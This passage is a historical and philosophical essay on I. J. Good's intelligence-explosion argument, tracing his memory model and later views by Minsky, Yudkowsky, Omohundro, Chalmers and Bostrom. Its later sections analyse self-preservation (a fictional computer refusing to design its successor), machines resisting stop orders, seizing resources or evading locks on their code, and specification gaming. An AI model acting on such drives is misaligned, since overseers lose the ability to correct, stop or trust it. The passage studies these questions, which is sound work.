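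Designers of later memory models economised in a similar way. Langston's university course notes, *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, describe the principle of "cognitive economy", by which a model stores a fact once, at the highest level where it applies. The fact that animals breathe is stored with "animal", not with "robin", "trout" and every other species. Langston adds that the principle came from computers with little memory and that the brain may not have the same limitation. The same doubt applies to Good's argument, although his saving on links would still matter in a large memory, because too many links slow the search.

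### Labelled networks

Good's web of associations resembles, but is not the same as, a *semantic network*, a diagram of concepts joined by links that show how the concepts are related. The botanist and linguist R. H. Richens used semantic networks for machine translation in the 1950s. *Preprogramming for Mechanical Translation* (Richens, 1956) proposed turning a sentence into a "semantic net" of "naked ideas", from which a machine could produce a sentence in another language. The net for "the dog bites the cat" represents teeth that are part of the dog making strong contact with the cat, and numbers on the links show which animal has the teeth. *General Program for Mechanical Translation between Any Two Languages* (Richens, 1956) described a related notation, which Richens called Nude because it stripped ideas of the peculiarities of any one language.

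Good wrote of his associations between words that "kinds of association are here being ignored". His measure is also the same in both directions. "Dog" is as strongly associated with "cat" as "cat" is with "dog", so the measure can't distinguish "dog bites cat" from "cat bites dog". The order in which assemblies fire could preserve some of this information, but he set syntax aside as too difficult for the time being. He must have known something of the Cambridge group to which Richens belonged, because he cited two of its reports, both about clumps.

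A year after Good's paper, Ross Quillian's *Semantic Memory* (1966) presented a model of human memory based on labelled links. Quillian's program could compare the meanings of two English words by searching a network for paths between them, then state in English what it had found. A trained person had built the network largely by hand, using a dictionary and common knowledge. Quillian wanted the memory to answer questions that nobody had anticipated when storing the information, which requires inference as well as retrieval.

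Good and Quillian both took a word's meaning to consist of its connections. Quillian (1967), in *Word Concepts*, defined a word's full concept as everything that can be reached by following links from it, together with the relations among those things. A network like his could record that passengers pay a fare and that a bus runs on wheels, so a program might work out which of these facts also applies to a ferry. But the network contained only what someone had put in, and Quillian did not address how people acquire such knowledge. Good's net was supposed to learn its associations from experience and weigh them by probability. It would have been much easier to fill with knowledge than Quillian's network, but much harder to reason with.

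### From eigenvectors to attention

Good's statistical approach has had the more successful descendants, in that later systems use very similar mathematics. His most striking anticipation of them is a method he described in a single paragraph. It begins with a table showing how often each index term occurs in each document. Good took logarithms, adjusted the table so that every row and column added up to zero, and proposed finding its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is roughly a pattern of terms that tend to occur in the same documents, or of documents that tend to use the same terms. Each term and each document then has a list of numbers showing how strongly it takes part in each pattern. The correlation between a term's list and a document's list measures how relevant the term is to the document, even if the document never uses it.

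In 1990 Scott Deerwester and four colleagues introduced latent semantic analysis, which finds the same kinds of pattern in the same kind of table as Good's method. It let them retrieve a document about cars for someone who had asked about automobiles. They kept only the hundred or so strongest patterns and weighted them by strength, whereas Good kept every pattern and standardised them all to the same length, so that an accident of wording in a few documents could count as much as a major subject. Discarding the weak patterns makes "bus" and "ferry" more alike than they are in the raw counts, which is what Good wanted from his clumps. He had expected the calculation to be "exceedingly great", as it would have been on the computers of 1965.

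Word vectors, which became popular after 2013, also represent each word by a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. A program learns them by predicting which words occur near which others. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one of the most widely used methods in effect compresses a table of the logarithms of association factors, shifted by a constant. Good wanted these quantities for his 450 million pairs. With 300 numbers for each of 30,000 words, the vectors contain nine million numbers, a fiftieth of the number of pairs.

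Modern language models also retrieve by association when processing text. For each word, a mechanism called attention computes a list of numbers, called a query, and compares it with another list for each earlier word. The better the match, the more the model draws on that word. Adding a fixed amount to a match's score multiplies its weight relative to the others, much as adding information multiplies a probability in Good's formula. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention performs the same calculation as one step of retrieval in a modern form of the Hopfield network, an associative memory that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982.

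Good's reciter of pi has a fairly close counterpart in language models. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these models learn to look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. But attention does not depend on a trace that fades after ten seconds, and a model can use a word from many pages back as easily as the last one, as long as it is within the amount of text the model can take in. Attention also blends information from many earlier words, whereas Good's assemblies compete until one wins.

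This supports the general idea that a machine can do much with language by learning which things go together and using those associations to predict what comes next. It does not confirm the subassembly theory as an account of the brain. Language models also handle relations that Good left out. For example, they can usually tell who bit whom, though nobody labelled the links for them.

### The missing account of design

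Good's theory concerns what comes to mind next, given what was just in mind. He applied it to recalling a name and forming the idea of a vehicle, but never to designing a machine, the one activity on which the intelligence explosion depends. He conceded that the greatest mental achievements "depend on more than memory", but did not say what else they require.

In the 1958 lecture, Good defined understanding, for an automaton, as an adequate way of symbolising, coding or classifying the things it encounters. A designer needs that, but must also devise something nobody has encountered and judge whether it would work. For example, an engineer who wants a cheaper computer memory can recall every kind in use and sort them by speed and price without designing a new one.

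The paper comes closest to this problem in its treatment of statistics. Good thought that one of the main difficulties in the theory of recall was estimating the probability of events that have never occurred, and he connected this with intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. The behaviour of an untried machine is such an event. If a new component resembles a familiar one, a designer can guess how it will behave, just as the traveller can guess that a ferry charges a fare. The guess is likely to fail where the new component differs from the old in a way that matters, as a guess that the ferry has wheels would, and an original design may have many such differences.

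Good also suggested that ordinary language, or something more like it than like formal logic, may be "an essential ingredient of scientific imagination". He gave no example, but an inventor can say that a wing should work like a sail before anyone can write down the equations, and a machine restricted to logic could not use so vague a remark. Language is less help in deciding whether the remark is right, because a perpetual motion machine is as easy to describe as a steam engine.

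Good's comments on chess, however, suggest that ideas that seem imaginative to an amateur are routine to a master. If so, much of an engineer's imagination may also be routine, and a machine with enough experience could learn it. This is plausible for choosing a standard gearbox or laying out a familiar circuit. But learning what masters know would only bring the machine up to their level, and Good's machine has to go far beyond it.

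An ultraintelligent machine would need new ideas to design other machines, and Good's theory has a place where they could enter. He wrote that when no existing assembly receives enough support to fire, either a new assembly becomes active or the next thought is very much of a non sequitur. He did not explain how the machine could distinguish the two. A person with a strange idea for an engine often can't tell either, and finds out by making a drawing, doing some calculations and building a model.

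The machine that Good described had equipment for at least some of this. The net might have proposed designs, and the attached computer might have calculated how they would perform and returned the results to the net as new clues. Subassemblies last for seconds or minutes and a design takes months, but Good wanted the machine to keep a complete record of its experiences, on photographic film if necessary, and this could have stored the work in progress. The arrangement is reasonable, and chess programs that combine learned judgement with calculation work in a somewhat similar way. But Good did not propose it for designing machines, and he said nothing about how the net would learn to propose good designs.

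Good could leave this out because his definition of an ultraintelligent machine included skill at design, but the definition gives no reason to think that a net of assemblies would meet it. Engineers who built the net exactly as Good described, and found that it worked, would have a machine that could recall everything it had learned about computers, but they would still have to find out whether it could design one.

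## Does the 1965 argument need a machine with goals of its own?

In the 1965 paper, Good discussed what a machine might want only once. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job, a wish that hindered the intelligence explosion. He had just remarked that people seldom discussed the explosion outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

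Good gave neither the story's title nor its author. The most likely candidate is "The Day of Reckoning" by Jackson W. Granholm, which the magazine *Computers and Automation* printed in July 1956. In the story, scientists decide that calculating machines are now good enough to take over the design of calculating machines. A team writes the requirements for the best possible calculator as equations, which graduate students turn into coded instructions for a giant computer called SUPERVAC. The bookseller Ptak (2011) recounts the ending. When the scientists ask for the detailed design of the computer's "superior successor", SUPERVAC, which has worked perfectly until then, begins to behave erratically. After about twelve hours it replies that it has an "excellent position" and does not wish to give it up.

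The plot closely fits Good's one-line description, and he knew the magazine, which had published an article of his in 1959. But the joke is obvious, and someone else may have made it too. Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, surveyed computer stories for the same magazine and discussed none in which a machine refuses to design its successor. She warned that her survey was incomplete, and since she left out Granholm's story, she could easily have left out another like it.

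Whichever story it was, Good raised it as a possible difficulty. In the paragraph before, he had argued for the explosion without mentioning what the machine would want. If the explosion had depended on a machine's desire for better machines, a machine with the opposite desire would have been a serious counterexample, and he would have had to explain why most machines would not be like it. He did not try to explain this, but replied in one sentence that the difficulty would not be insuperable "even if machines can be egotistical", because the machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment".

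### Replacing a machine and rebuilding it

Good's main argument is about a machine that designs a successor, but his reply is about a machine that modifies itself. These two routes to a better machine differ much as building a new hospital differs from rebuilding an old one. A city can build a new hospital on an empty site, to a new plan, and close the old one when the new one is ready. If it rebuilds the old hospital ward by ward with the patients still inside, the building has to work as a hospital at every stage, and the new wards have to fit the old corridors.

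A successor can also use principles that the present machine does not use at all. A machine that acquires new equipment has to keep working while it changes, and the equipment has to work with what is already there, so there may be excellent designs that it cannot reach through any series of small working changes. Good's word "gradually" suggests that he expected improvement through new equipment to be slower, though "out of all recognition" suggests that he saw no particular limit to how far it could go.

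It is less clear that an egotistical machine would agree to this. SUPERVAC wants to keep its position, so it might welcome a larger memory that made it harder to replace. But a machine that wanted to stay as it was would have reason to refuse the memory as well as the successor, since being changed beyond all recognition is not very different from being replaced. Good's reply works for a machine attached to its job, but much less well if the machine is attached to its present character.

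Good also left open who would acquire the equipment. The machine might order and install it itself, or it might only recommend what engineers should install. If engineers install it, the machine needs no goals of its own, as long as it doesn't resist being improved.

He could also have replied that the engineers might ask the reluctant machine for a faster memory without mentioning that it was for a rival, though an ultraintelligent machine would presumably guess. Or they might build another machine of the same ability and train it differently, if they could find out what had made the first one selfish. In both cases, the explosion would go ahead despite what the first machine wanted.

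An ultraintelligent machine might have good reason to be reluctant, since people might dismantle it once it becomes obsolete. A few lines further on, Good listed whether they should do so as one of the ethical problems of his subject.

### What Good's wording implies

Much of the 1965 paper describes a machine that works on request. Good expected it to be "called upon to translate languages", and perhaps to produce fine prose and poetry at high speed. It learns from an instructor and later teaches that instructor. It tells people how to keep it under control. In the 1958 lecture, people also put the machine to work on a better one.

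The machine also gives some orders. Good wanted it to have an ordinary computer "at its beck and call", and in his conclusions he put that computer and the information-retrieval installation under the machine's direct control. This operational autonomy does not require the machine to have goals of its own. It could direct other equipment to translate a novel without having chosen the novel or wanted to translate anything.

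Other passages suggest a machine with more of a will. Good meant to train it by positive and negative reinforcement, and an animal trained with rewards often comes to seek them. A dog that has learned to sit for biscuits, for example, may also learn to wait by the biscuit tin. A machine might likewise come to seek its rewards, or it might only get better at giving right answers. Good did not say which he expected. In his account of children, the brain's pleasure centres serve only to reinforce what the child learns, and he did not describe a child or a machine that plans how to get more reinforcement.

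The artificial limbs, which Good wanted for the teacher's convenience, are weaker evidence because limbs let a machine act on the world without giving it goals of its own.

A better argument for a machine with a will comes from Good's theory of the cortex. He supposed that when activity in the cortex is low, the brain's central control increases it until another assembly fires. A net built this way would keep producing one thought after another while it was awake, even after it had finished a task and nobody had asked it anything. Goal-directed autonomy requires this kind of unprompted activity, but it also requires a goal that the activity serves. A train of thought need not have one. People who lie awake going over an old conversation, for example, are seldom trying to achieve anything.

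Good mentioned a lasting goal most plainly in his 1958 lecture, where he wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. That aim would protect people only if it persisted from one task to the next. But he introduced it only after describing the explosion, as a safety measure, and did not suggest that the machines would need it to design anything.

By 1965 the safeguard had become the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition would be unnecessary if the machine were sure to cooperate, so Good must have thought that it might not. For example, its teacher might never have taught it to volunteer such information, or its designers might have built in the refusal. In "The Pacifist", a story that Ascher describes, the designer fits his computer with a censor circuit, after which it solves problems in pure mathematics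 but answers military ones with insults. That computer refuses because of its designer's convictions and need not have any of its own.

Still, "docile" usually describes animals and children rather than machines, and together with the remark about egotism it suggests that Good took the possibility of a wilful machine seriously. This does not imply that he thought the explosion required one. He attached the condition of docility to his claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, which comes after the sentence about the explosion. On his reasoning, a machine that was not docile could still start an explosion, and people would then be in trouble. In the paper's conclusions, Good repeated that the machine would be the last invention, gave the explosion as the reason, and did not mention docility.

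Good seems to have pictured a machine that usually does what people ask but might turn out to have wishes of its own. He treated those wishes as a hazard and never used them to explain how one machine would lead to the next.

### Three machines with the same ability

Good never mentions the machine having goals of its own, but his argument may still need them. His premises, that the machine can surpass people and that it could design better machines, are about ability. We can test whether ability is enough by imagining three machines that are equally good at design and differ only in how they come to do it.

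The *oracle*, to borrow Good's word from 1951, answers questions about design and does nothing else. In each round, people ask the questions, put the answers together, decide whether to build the result, and build it. The speed of each round depends on how long these steps take, and so on how much a single answer can contain. Granholm's scientists asked for an entire machine in one sentence. An ultraintelligent machine ought to be able to reply with a complete set of drawings, because producing a complete design is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses everyone. If people insist on short answers, perhaps because they want to follow the reasoning, they may have to ask thousands of questions. An explosion can follow either way, provided people keep asking and building and each new oracle improves enough on the last.

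The *contractor* takes on a whole project. Someone asks it for a machine that designs better than the present one and costs no more. It works for as long as it needs to, runs its own simulations, delivers the drawings and stops. People still approve and build each design and commission the next round, so the speed depends mostly on their approvals and factories. An explosion can follow here too. People have less to do than with the oracle, since they don't have to break the work into questions or fit the answers together.

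The *self-starter* has goals that last from one task to the next, and it begins a new round whenever it judges that a better machine would advance them. It designs without waiting for permission, but to build, it has to control factories or persuade people to use theirs. The artificial limbs that Good suggested for the classroom would be little help in making millions of components. Once it has the means to build, an explosion can follow without any further decision by people.

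But a machine's own goals can prevent an explosion as well as start one. SUPERVAC's lasting goal stops it from designing a successor. A self-starter with some larger aim also has to consider whether a successor would share that aim, since a cleverer machine with a different one could undo all its work. If it can't be sure, it may choose not to design the successor. The contractor has nothing at stake, so it hands over the design.

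The durations here are invented to illustrate how much time lasting goals might save. The oracle's owners need 150 days to ask their questions and assemble the answers, while the other two machines need a week to produce a design. People take 30 days to approve each successor, except for the self-starter's successors, which it builds without asking. A successor made of new hardware takes 180 days to build, and one that is only a new program takes a day to install. The table runs to 25 rounds. If the machines get 10% better at design in each round, they will be about eleven times as good by the end.

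| | Oracle | Contractor | Self-starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and designing | 150 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Approval | 30 days | 30 days | none |
| One round with new hardware | 360 days | 217 days | 187 days |
| One round with a new program | 181 days | 38 days | 8 days |
| 25 rounds with new hardware | 25 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| 25 rounds with new programs | 12 years | 2.6 years | 7 months |

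If the improvements require new hardware, a machine with lasting goals gets there only about two years before one that waits for commissions, because both spend most of the time waiting for the factory. If they require only new programs, the machine with lasting goals takes about a fifth as long as the other. Good's machine, with its billions of artificial neurons, would have been closer to the hardware case, so lasting goals would have made little difference to the timetable.

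The contractor's owners could also save the 30 days by approving several rounds in advance. They might tell it to design a better machine, install it and pass on the same instruction, stopping after the tenth generation. The process would then be as fast as the self-starter's, but the machines' goal would come from people and end once the task was done.

### The goals that design itself requires

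One could object that the contractor already has goals, because design is a search and a search needs a target. To design a faster memory, it has to pursue the same target for weeks, reject thousands of layouts, choose which to test next and notice when a promising idea has failed.

Good's account of thinking supports the objection. In the 1958 lecture, he defined learning only for an organization that has an aim, so by his definition a machine without an aim could not learn. In 1965 he said that choosing rationally among hypotheses, for further thought or for action, requires taking account of utilities (how much each outcome is worth) as well as probabilities. He added that one must also allow for the resources the thinking uses. No machine could follow this advice unless some results counted for more than others.

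A designing machine must have a goal while it designs, as the objection says, but it doesn't follow that the machine must keep that goal afterward. In Good's ideal library search, the stopping point depends on how important the search is. The customer determines that importance, and it doesn't affect the next customer's search.

Good's theory of the brain also allowed for temporary goals. In explaining how A. C. Aitken recited pi, Good assumed that Aitken was in the right psychological "set", a state of readiness for a particular task that affects which thought comes next. When Aitken finished reciting and went to lunch, he would have entered a different set, and the digit 3 would no longer have made him think of 1. A machine could hold the goal of designing a faster memory in the same way. Good gave no comparable account of a desire that persists through every change of set.

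A chess program is a slightly harder case, because it plays to win every game, so in a sense its aim persists. But it acts only when someone starts a game. Between games it doesn't look for weaker opponents or try to stop its owner from switching it off, so it does not have goal-directed autonomy.

The distinction is less sharp for very long tasks. Suppose someone tells the contractor to keep designing better machines until it is told to stop, and every successor inherits the instruction. After fifty generations, an observer would have trouble telling the contractor from a self-starter that values good engineering for its own sake. The difference would appear when someone gave the order to stop, because the contractor would obey it, while the self-starter would have a reason to continue and perhaps to prevent the order from reaching it.

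A machine with a temporary goal can also do harm while the goal lasts. If it has to finish a design by Friday, it might take over computers that other people need, or ignore a message cancelling the project, because either would help it finish. The goal's expiry limits how long this can go on, but that limit is much less reassuring for a ten-year task than for a week-long one.

A machine with no lasting goals of its own could design a successor that has them. It might do so by mistake, or because a machine that starts its own projects did best on the test its users had set. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, so he could not promise that they would lack such goals too. His argument can start without a machine that has goals of its own, but it does not rule out such a machine in a later generation.

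### Waiting for people

Another objection is that the oracle and the contractor would work, but people would make them too slow. A process that had to pause every month for a committee would hardly seem like an explosion.

The committee's delay would matter more as the machines improved. The contractor's week of design might shrink to an hour, but the committee would still take 30 days and installation another day, so each round would still take about 31 days. If each round still brought a 10% gain, the machines' ability at design would roughly triple every year. A self-starter might improve far faster, but even at this rate the machines would outpace human engineers.

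So the delay would slow an explosion long before it prevented one. Good's prediction that machines would leave human intelligence far behind could come true at almost any pace. This defence has a limit, because "explosion" means something rapid. If people took ten years over each round, 25 rounds would take 250 years, and it would be silly to call that an explosion.

People can also stop the process altogether. The oracle and the contractor need someone to begin every round, and the owners might decide that the machine they have is good enough, or that the next one frightens them. Good never considered that they might stop. The enormous value he put on an ultraintelligent machine would be a strong reason to want another, but only if that value was positive, and he wasn't sure it would be. If several owners had such machines, one owner's refusal to continue wouldn't stop the rest, so a halt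 would require all of them to agree or somebody to compel them.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is hardest to defend on this point. If the machine were an oracle or a contractor, he would have had to predict that people would keep asking for better machines, and his definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't cover people's choices. For a self-starter, he would have had to predict the machine's own goals, and his only example was a machine that wanted to keep its job.

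## How later writers gave the designing machine goals, or did without them, 1966 to 2019

Good had written about a machine that designs another machine, but in September 1966 Marvin Minsky wrote in *Scientific American* about a program that improves itself. Minsky thought such a program would need some understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. It could then work on itself as it would on any other problem. Existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but Minsky predicted that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once people had written one with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Fifty years later, *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprinted the passage in *Scientific American*, but omitted a sentence in which Minsky expected signs of consciousness and intuition as the machine improved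 both itself and its model of itself.

A designer must recognise an improvement, and Good's theory of the brain did not explain how a machine would do so. Minsky's two requirements are abilities, so neither explains why the program would start. In 1966 a programmer set every problem that a program worked on, so Minsky may have assumed someone would set this one.

Darrach (1970), writing in *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine which had begun to educate itself would reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Other researchers called the timetable somewhat wishful, and many said they would need 15 years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. A machine can educate itself without redesigning anything, because it can gain knowledge without changing how it is built.

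### Good's later views

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He stressed its dangers as well as its promise and suggested starting an association to deal with them. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", which depended on computers helping countries to cooperate. In a December 1993 interview, which Banks (1996) published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, he recalled that the perceptron and Hebb's book had prompted him to write the 1965 paper. He had thought neural nets as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine, and he pointed out that brains use both.

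The 1965 paper opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a 1998 biographical note written in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. He added that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

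The documentary filmmaker James Barrat made the note public in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. An excerpt from the book, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, explains where the note came from. Good wrote it when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, later gave a copy to Barrat, who thought that probably only she had known it existed. The society's profile, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, confirms the award and the year but omits the remark. A longer biography from the society also omits it. The quotation therefore rests on Pendleton's copy and Barrat's transcription, but there is no obvious reason to doubt either, and the joke about the deus ex machina sounds like Good.

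Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The words Barrat quotes show that Good changed his mind about the outcome. He did not withdraw the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and in 1965 he was already unsure whether the ultraintelligent machine's value would be positive or negative.

In 1965 Good had not considered that people might stop asking for better machines. Judging by the note, he thought by 1998 that they couldn't stop, because each country would fear falling behind the others. On that view people supply the motive for building the machines, even if they would all prefer to stop. It is less clear what Good meant by "taking over." The machines might seize control because they want it, or people might hand them decision after decision because other countries have done so. If people did build the machine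 in their own image, it might also have ambitions like theirs, but Good only hinted at this.

### A system built to rewrite itself

Minsky's self-improving program became a research proposal around 2000 under the name "seed AI", meaning a system built to understand and rewrite itself. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished it from what he called weakly self-improving processes, in which something of roughly constant ability works on a growing stock of material. For example, human knowledge has grown faster and faster, while the brains that produce it have stayed much the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because improvements in its code would make it better at writing code.

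This distinction partly answers Chollet's later point that people have used tools to make better tools for centuries without an explosion, because the brains using the tools did not change. Chollet could reply with his main claim, that the tools do part of the improving.

Yudkowsky expected a weak system to improve itself slowly. At first it would do no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes code run faster without changing its design. It would apply a fixed set of routines and stop when it had used them all. Later it might improve a few of its own components, while the programmers did nearly all the important work. If the programmers then made the system cleverer, it might improve one of those components again, but the second improvement might be too small to lead to another. At a still later stage, the system and the programmers would make the same kinds of improvement,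 though the programmers would still be better at it. Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would not spare the programmers the initial work of making the system intelligent.

He nevertheless thought a machine might overtake people at programming before it matched them in general. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, because evolution gave us no sense for code comparable to sight, but designers could give a machine one.

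Yudkowsky's stages are defined by what the system can do. Its initial purpose comes from the programmers, who build it to improve itself. "Tool-level AI" either behaves as programmers directly specify or learns in one domain by methods fixed in advance. Yudkowsky criticised its abilities rather than its lack of a will, and considered it overrated as a step towards more complex systems.

Later writers often read self-improvement back into Good. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), for example, write that machines could reach levels of intelligence far above ours through "recursive self-improvement" and then quote Good's passage, though it describes a machine that designs other machines. The two ideas are easy to conflate, but doing so makes goals look more necessary than they are, because it is natural to ask what a machine would gain by improving itself. Few people would ask what a draughtsman gains,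 beyond his fee, from the improved engine he has drawn for a client.

### Omohundro's reason to improve

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained what a machine would gain by improving itself in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A system with a goal looks ahead and chooses the actions that seem most likely to achieve it. Some changes to its own software or hardware would make it better at everything it does afterwards, so it has a reason to make them whether its goal is to win at chess or cure a disease. Omohundro called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He argued that such systems would also tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed.

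The longer a machine's goal lasts, the more reason it has to improve itself. Suppose a machine can spend ten hours rewriting itself and then work 10% faster. If its task ends in 80 hours, rewriting leaves it 70 hours, in which it does 77 hours' worth of work at its old speed, less than the 80 it would have done unchanged. It breaks even at 110 hours. If the goal lasts a year, or 8,760 hours, it does 9,625 hours' worth and gains more than a month. Omohundro was thinking of systems that count the benefits over their entire future, for which almost any lasting improvement is worthwhile. A machine whose goal ends with a week-long task has much less reason to improve itself, though a ten-year task would give it nearly as much reason as a goal of its own.

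Omohundro's argument assumes goals, because he defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. A reason for self-improvement follows fairly easily from this definition, but the definition leaves out a machine that produces a design when asked and has no goals beyond that. The argument explains why a machine with lasting goals would probably try to improve itself, but it would be circular to use it to show that Good's machine must have such goals.

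Within those limits it is a strong argument, partly because the drive would be hard to block. If people locked a machine out of its own code, Omohundro thought, it would treat the lock as another problem to solve. If they built it to feel revulsion at changing its code, it might build a separate, improved version of itself, or design assistants to do its harder calculations. Good's reply about the egotistical machine had described the reverse, a machine that modifies itself to avoid designing a successor.

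The tendency to preserve goals complicates this. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books would resist a change that made it enjoy burning them, because it would then destroy what it now values. The same tendency would make it wary of designing a successor, like the self-starter that can't be sure a cleverer machine would share its aim.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave Good's argument its most careful philosophical form. By "AI" he means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

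1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Before too long, therefore, there will be AI++.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a more cautious timeline than Good's forecast for the year 2000.

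He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to imitate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledged that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck.

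The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction does not qualify, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain doesn't obviously qualify either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is closer to the original but no more intelligent. But if people first reach AI by programming, training or artificial evolution, they can probably improve the program or extend the training. If they reach it by copying a brain, Chalmers expected the copies to help them find an extendible method.

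People could do all of this second step themselves. The step also gives some support to Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as an ordinary machine intelligence, because a method that has reached the human level is unlikely to fail just above it. It does not support his specific figure.

Good's own reasoning enters at the third premise. Call the first AI+ AI<sub>1</sub> and its creator AI<sub>0</sub>, and let δ (delta) be the ratio of their intelligence. If AI<sub>1</sub> can design better than its creator by at least the same ratio, it can create an AI<sub>2</sub> that exceeds it by at least δ, and so on:

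intelligence of AI<sub>*n*</sub> ≥ δ<sup>*n*</sup> × intelligence of AI<sub>0</sub>

If each generation multiplies intelligence by a factor δ of 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The crucial assumption is what Chalmers called a *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if the returns to design effort shrink too fast, but it only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

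Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It can rely instead on an ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, as long as the ability is linked to something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. This is an advance on Good, whose definition required the machine to excel at every intellectual activity.

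Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles by where they would interrupt the process. Structural obstacles would prevent the ability from amplifying itself, perhaps because intelligence has an upper limit near our own or because the returns diminish. Correlation obstacles would leave the amplified ability useless for anything else, for example if machines became better at programming but not at science. Manifestation obstacles would leave the ability unused. They include disasters, shortages of energy or money, and what Chalmers called motivational defeaters.

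A motivational defeater is either a lack of motivation or a contrary motivation. Most people might not want to create AI+, or governments might use law, money or armed force to prevent it. The machines might not want to create successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they were intelligent enough to see that a successor would not be in their interests. SUPERVAC had seen this in 1956. Chalmers imagined a supporter of the argument replying that a single AI+ would be enough if it greatly valued creating still better ones. He thought this might well be right if that machine came first, but that otherwise other AI+ systems might control it.

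He treated motive as a possible defeater because the rest of his argument concerns capacity, and showing that each machine can create a better one does not show that it will. So he stipulated that systems use their capacities unless something prevents them, and listed motivation among the things that might. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he thought it far from obvious that there would be any.

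Chalmers counted a mere lack of motivation as a defeater, so his condition "absent defeaters" already assumes that somebody or something wants each new machine built. The label is slightly misleading because it suggests that the explosion would go ahead on its own unless something got in the way. Chalmers does not specify in his argument who wants the machines. It could be their owners at every step, and the mathematics would be the same.

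Chalmers briefly considered a machine that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but "lacks goals of its own". He thought it would probably be safer in responsible hands, but he doubted that it was feasible, expected any explosion involving such machines to be limited, and thought that people would eventually build autonomous machines anyway. The last worry is reasonable. The expectation of a limited explosion is harder to reconcile with his own analysis, in which programming ability alone might be enough for an explosion, because a machine that only answers questions could be an excellent programmer. From then on, he assumed that the machines would have values.

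### Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave machines without goals of their own more attention. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in 2003, had already described a superintelligence that would do the research itself, with motivations that its designers would choose. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he asked what kind of system it should be, and distinguished four:

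- An *oracle* answers questions.
- A *genie* carries out a command, then waits for the next one.
- A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range objectives.
- A *tool* is software that does what its users set it to do and that nobody has designed to pursue goals.

A genie told to design a better machine would work much like the contractor, which takes on a whole design project and then stops. A sovereign resembles the self-starter, although people might give it its mandate. Bostrom thought genies and sovereigns differ less than they seem to, because a genie powerful enough to carry out a sweeping command could do as much damage in the process as a sovereign could.

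Tools are the hardest case for the view that advanced machines must have goals, because ordinary software, such as a route finder, seems to have none. Bostrom agreed that such software is usually safe, but he thought this was partly because it isn't very powerful. People might want a tool to solve problems they did not know how to solve themselves. They would then state what counts as a solution and let the software search for one. Bostrom saw two ways a sufficiently powerful search could go wrong.

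The solution might meet the stated conditions in a way nobody intended. Bostrom illustrates this with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used variation and selection to design electronic circuits. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the winning circuits had instead become a crude radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. Ashby's intelligence-amplifier would have had the same weakness, because it came to rest in any state that met its conditions.

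To solve a hard problem well, software might also have to manage its own search, planning which possibilities to explore first, what data to collect and how to use the available computers. If it looked widely enough for a plan likely to succeed in time, it might find one that began with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. The software would then behave like an agent, although nobody had given it a goal beyond solving the problem. Bostrom concluded that it might be safer to build an agent deliberately, with goals that people could inspect, than to let a search produce one by accident.

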